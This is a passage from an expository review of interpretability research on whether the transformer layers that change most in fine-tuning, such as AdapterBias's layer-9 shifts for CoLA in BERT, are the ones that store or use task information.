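It may seem obvious that training would make the largest change where a change has the most effect, but this depends on how the layers divide the work. Suppose two layers have shifts of size a₁ and a₂, and the score for the correct answer rises by

s₁a₁ + s₂a₂

where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3, so the second layer has three times the leverage. If the score must rise by 10, plain gradient descent from zero moves each shift in proportion to its leverage, reaching a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3. The layer with more leverage gets the larger shift.

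Now suppose that the layers have separate jobs, and each must raise its own score by 3. Then a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, so the layer with less leverage gets the larger shift. The optimiser also affects the result. In the shared job, AdamW would move both shifts to about 2.5, because it largely cancels differences in gradient size. A large shift is therefore ambiguous evidence even about a layer's leverage.

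Researchers could measure sensitivity directly by adding shifts of the same relative size at each layer of a trained model and recording how much the model's answers change. If layer 9 were the most sensitive for SST-2 and RTE as well as for CoLA, its sensitivity would have little to do with syntax.

### Which explanation fits CoLA best?

Amplification has the most independent support. In frozen BERT-base, layer 9 was the best layer for detecting unacceptable sentences by their surprisal, and the method mainly detected errors of word form. This result is close to what Fu and colleagues propose. But sentiment and tense are also easy to read at about this depth, so a property can be readable at layer 9 without being the reason for the shift.

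Leverage could contribute, but it could explain the contrast with RTE and MNLI only if it differed between tasks, perhaps because the tasks depend on different tokens or different directions in the representation.

The learning rate alone is also a poor explanation. CoLA and SST-2 had the same learning rate, batch size and length limit, yet the most obvious SST-2 shifts were in the last layer. The seed and the starting values are harder to rule out. When Houlsby and colleagues gave their own adapters large random starting weights, performance fell more on CoLA than on MNLI, so CoLA may be unusually sensitive to the starting weights.

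If the reported figure is correct, the penalised version of AdapterBias removed about three quarters of the linear-function parameters for CoLA and still scored higher than the original. So some of the original token weights may have been larger than the task required.

Researchers could test syntax against most of the alternatives by keeping CoLA's sentences and all the training settings but replacing the labels with ones that don't depend on grammar, such as whether the sentence mentions a person. If layer 9 still had the largest shift, syntax would be a poor explanation. If the peak moved consistently across several seeds, the training settings and general leverage would be less likely explanations.

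### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning also matter most to the result. They fully fine-tuned four decoder models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B), which predict each token from the ones before it. They used two datasets each for sentiment classification (including SST-2), question answering and English-to-French translation.

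They measured the change in attention with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of proportions. For token i in one head, it is

KL = Σⱼ a_before(i, j) × log [a_before(i, j) / a_after(i, j)]

where a(i, j) is the attention weight that token i gives to token j. If a token first divides its attention equally between two others and then gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. They averaged this over tokens, test inputs and the heads in a layer.

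They measured changes in representations in two ways. The logit lens passes a layer's vectors through the model's final word predictor and checks how well they predict the correct answer. Centred kernel alignment compares the geometry of a layer's vectors before and after training, and a score of 1 means it is unchanged. Both measures showed the largest changes in the later layers. With centred kernel alignment, these were in roughly the last tenth of the model, much as in the similarity studies of BERT.

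To estimate which parts of the model matter, they used edge attribution patching. This method treats the model as a network in which each edge carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, into the input of another. It needs a corrupted copy of each input with the important information missing. For sentiment, they masked the words that revealed the answer, such as *tedious* in "a sometimes tedious film". The score of the edge from component u to component v is

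S(u → v) = |average of ∇ · (a − a′)|

Here a is the input to v for the original sentence, and a′ is that input with u's contribution taken from the corrupted copy. The gradient ∇ measures how fast the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer changes with each number in a. If a = (2, 1), a′ = (0.5, 1.5) and ∇ = (0.4, −0.2), the score is 0.4 × 1.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.7, so corrupting this edge should cut the lead by about 0.7. Li and colleagues kept the 400 edges with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

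They summarised how concentrated the importance was with the normalised entropy

H = −Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) log p(ℓ) / log L

where p(ℓ) is layer ℓ's share of the total and L is the number of layers. An even spread gives 1, and a single important layer gives 0. The entropy of the importance scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. In a twelve-layer model, three equally important layers would give about 0.44 and six would give about 0.72, so the more spread-out cases are hardly confined to a few layers. The entropy for attention change was substantially higher.

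The layers whose attention changed most were not necessarily the most important, and Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak. They support this with plots by layer and the entropies, but report no correlation coefficient across layers. The entropies alone can't show that the most changed layers differ from the most important ones, because a concentrated distribution and a spread-out one can peak at the same layer.

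Because the edge scores are approximate, the researchers checked them by replacing the signals on the top 400 edges with those from the corrupted inputs. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The method therefore finds edges that matter more than most, though the large drop for random edges suggests that part of the damage comes from disturbing so many at once. This check supports the choice of edges as a group rather than the exact ranking of layers.

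The choice of corruption also affects the ranking. Replacing the mask in GPT-2's sentiment inputs with words such as *neutral* produced edge scores that had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.72 with the original ones. That correlation is strong, but an individual layer could still move up or down in the ranking.

The study weakens the general case for inferring a layer's importance from how much it changes, but it provides little evidence about CoLA at layer 9 because it included neither BERT nor an acceptability task. Its measures of change also accumulate from layer to layer, and a measure of the change each layer itself adds might match importance better.

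Applying attribution to AdapterBias would also require some care. The same kind of approximation estimates the effect of removing one layer's shift on the training error as

Σᵢ αᵢ(v · gᵢ) = v · ∂E/∂v

But training pushes ∂E/∂v towards zero, so on the training data the estimate would be close to zero for every layer, even one whose shift the model depends on heavily. Researchers would instead have to remove the shift, or average the gradient while gradually scaling the shift from zero to full size.

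*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, also shows that layers can change by similar amounts but differ greatly in importance. It compares versions of a 64-layer code-writing model whose programs time out at different rates. Training had changed the weights of most layers by nearly the same amount. When the researchers combined layers from two versions, swapping eight middle layers produced about half of the difference in timeouts, while the first and last quarters made almost no difference. The eight middle layers had changed slightly more than average, so the amount of change gave some indication of importance, but it varied much less between layers than their effects on timeouts did.

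### Does it matter where the adapter goes?

There is also evidence that location matters. Instead of letting training distribute changes through the whole model, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, restricted them to certain layers. They used LoRA, an adapter method that freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

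W′ = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. The main experiments adapted eight early, eight middle or eight late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or all 32.

They taught the model five kinds of knowledge: new word meanings (such as "daxel" for bird), facts, rules of behaviour, causes and effects, and procedures. Acquisition is accuracy on direct and reworded questions about this knowledge. Transfer is accuracy in new contexts, such as a sentence about a daxel building a nest. Boundedness measures whether the model avoids applying the knowledge where it doesn't belong, for example by denying that a daxel is a chair. The table gives average percentages over three seeds for three of the five kinds.

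| What the model learned | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | Acquisition | 97.2 | 86.4 | 76.3 | 99.7 |
| Word meanings | Transfer | 40.6 | 50.7 | 55.0 | 84.9 |
| Word meanings | Boundedness | 68.0 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 39.7 |
| Facts | Acquisition | 32.4 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 89.6 |
| Facts | Transfer | 20.4 | 35.3 | 63.1 | 82.0 |
| Facts | Boundedness | 37.6 | 46.9 | 57.1 | 33.3 |
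| Procedures | Acquisition | 74.9 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Procedures | Transfer | 33.8 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Procedures | Boundedness | 44.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

Early layers were best for acquiring word meanings and late layers for facts, so location made a difference. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain that difference, since the main patterns largely remained when the researchers matched the capacity of the local and full adapters. This supports the broader idea behind the AdapterBias plot, that changes at different depths can work best for different tasks.

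But the best location also depends on what one measures. With early layers, the model acquired word meanings almost as well as with all layers, but its transfer score was less than half as high. With late layers, it acquired meanings less well than with early layers but transferred better. A single score such as CoLA's Matthews correlation could similarly fail to distinguish recognising familiar errors from applying a rule to new sentences.

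The depth also varied between models. Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the tests on Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen models without adjusting the amount of training for each. Late layers did better than early ones at transferring facts in all five models, and early layers did better than late ones at acquiring word meanings in four. The choice of model explained 34% of the variation in the profiles, more than the 25% explained by the kind of learning, which is a reason not to apply the exact depths to BERT. They caution that their results don't imply isolated modules or unique locations for what a model learns.

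None of the five objectives was syntax or sentiment. A comparable test for CoLA would train AdapterBias with shifts at only a few layers at a time, ideally covering every layer across the runs. The three windows in this study each spanned a quarter of the model, so a quarter went untested. If the middle window was centred and the others were at the two ends, the depth that corresponds to BERT-base's ninth layer fell in the gap between the middle and late windows.

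### What happens when researchers remove the adapters?

Restricting an adapter shows where a change can be sufficient, while removing one shows where a trained model depends on it. In the removal test by Houlsby and colleagues, described earlier, removing any single layer's adapters lowered accuracy by at most 2%, so no single layer's adapters were essential. The drops from twelve separate removals would add up to at most 24%, but removing all the adapters at once lowered MNLI accuracy by nearly twice that much. This suggests that the remaining layers can partly compensate when one loses its adapters.

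This is a problem for any claim that a task depends on one layer. If AdapterBias behaves similarly, layer 9 could have the largest shift for CoLA and still be dispensable. A small drop from removing that shift wouldn't show that the layer lacks syntax, since other layers might hold the same information. The comparison is imperfect because the adapters in that test included a non-linear step, so they could compute new information instead of only passing on what was already readable.

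In the same paper, fine-tuning only the top layer of BERT-base gave 77.8% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 84.4% for full fine-tuning. The eleven frozen layers below it therefore already provide much of what the task needs. Even if layer 12 changes a lot, that information could have come from almost any of them.

### Removing information instead of adapters

Removing a shift tests whether the model needs that adjustment. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can erase the property instead. In their amnesic probing experiments, Elazar and colleagues erased properties from each layer of BERT-base, one layer at a time, in addition to the erasures at the top described earlier. After each erasure, they let the remaining layers run and measured how much word prediction worsened.

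When a word was visible, a probe could read its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Erasing this information did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 percentage points. When the word was masked, erasure did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, even though a probe could read the part of speech accurately only in the last layers. So the layers where BERT used the information most differed from those where a probe could read it best, and they changed with the input. CoLA gives BERT visible words, so the results for visible words are more relevant here.

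Later layers can also rebuild information that a researcher has erased. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probe accuracy at later layers was 6 to 13 points below normal. When they removed it from a higher layer, accuracy was 17 to 46 points below normal. Their method removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers may recover the property from what remains. Erasing syntax at layer 9 could therefore make the model seem to use it less there than it does.

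The results for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, are especially hard to interpret. Removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in the final representation. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also cut it to 12%, so the drop provides little evidence about these relations in particular. Elazar and colleagues also measured word prediction rather than acceptability, and they didn't alter the [CLS] vector in their tests on lower layers. A test for CoLA would have to alter that vector too.

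Ravichander and colleagues' results are another reason to test directly whether a model uses the information. As described earlier, probes could read tense from their entailment models even though tense was irrelevant to the training task. The probes were hardly more accurate, at 80% to 83%, on models trained on the same amount of ordinary MNLI data. So finding syntax with a probe at layer 9 of a BERT trained on CoLA doesn't by itself show that the task made the model keep it.

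In newer language models too, information can be easy to read from a layer where it has little effect on the output. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the geometric structure of number size was clearest at layer 23. Changing the representation there along the direction for size affected the model's comparisons only 1.2 times as much as changing it along a random direction. At layer 5, where the structure was less clear, the effect was four times that of a random direction. The paper suggests that the later structure may serve another purpose, such as predicting the next word.

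Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, zeroed the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward steps in Llama-3-8B as it transformed sentences, for example from active to passive. The final third of the layers accounted for 38% of the total effect, only slightly more than if the effect were spread evenly across layers. Linear probes could distinguish the types of transformation almost perfectly. However, the training prompts named each type with a letter, so if the probed prompts did too, the probes may have read the letter rather than syntax. The study therefore provides some causal evidence on syntax, but does not show that a single layer handles it.

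### Finding a fact and changing it

Research on editing facts in language models tests whether changes work best where the information is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined methods that locate a fact in a model and then edit the weights there. One way to locate a fact is causal tracing. Researchers disrupt the words that identify the fact's subject, restore the original vector at one place in the model, and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. If the fact is stored at the layer where restoring the vector recovers the most probability, we might expect edits to that layer to work best.

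In tests on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, the tracing results were uncorrelated with the success of edits. Researchers could change a fact by editing weights at a different location from the one tracing had identified. AdapterBias makes the opposite inference, from where training changed the model to where the model holds the information. If the two locations are unrelated, neither inference is reliable.

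Hase and colleagues also point out that a successful edit at a suggested location does not show whether edits succeed more when the evidence for their location is stronger, whether a change there is necessary, or whether it is the best option. The CoLA result does not settle these questions either. AdapterBias performs well with its largest token weights at the ninth layer, but it might perform equally well if training could place shifts only at layer 7 or layer 11.

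The comparison is limited because a fact such as a city's location is a narrow association, while acceptability depends on many rules and on the particular sentence. Researchers also chose where to make each edit, whereas AdapterBias could use all twelve layers, and training produced the largest weights in the ninth. Those weights may be some evidence of where a change is useful, but BERT need not store or compute the information there.
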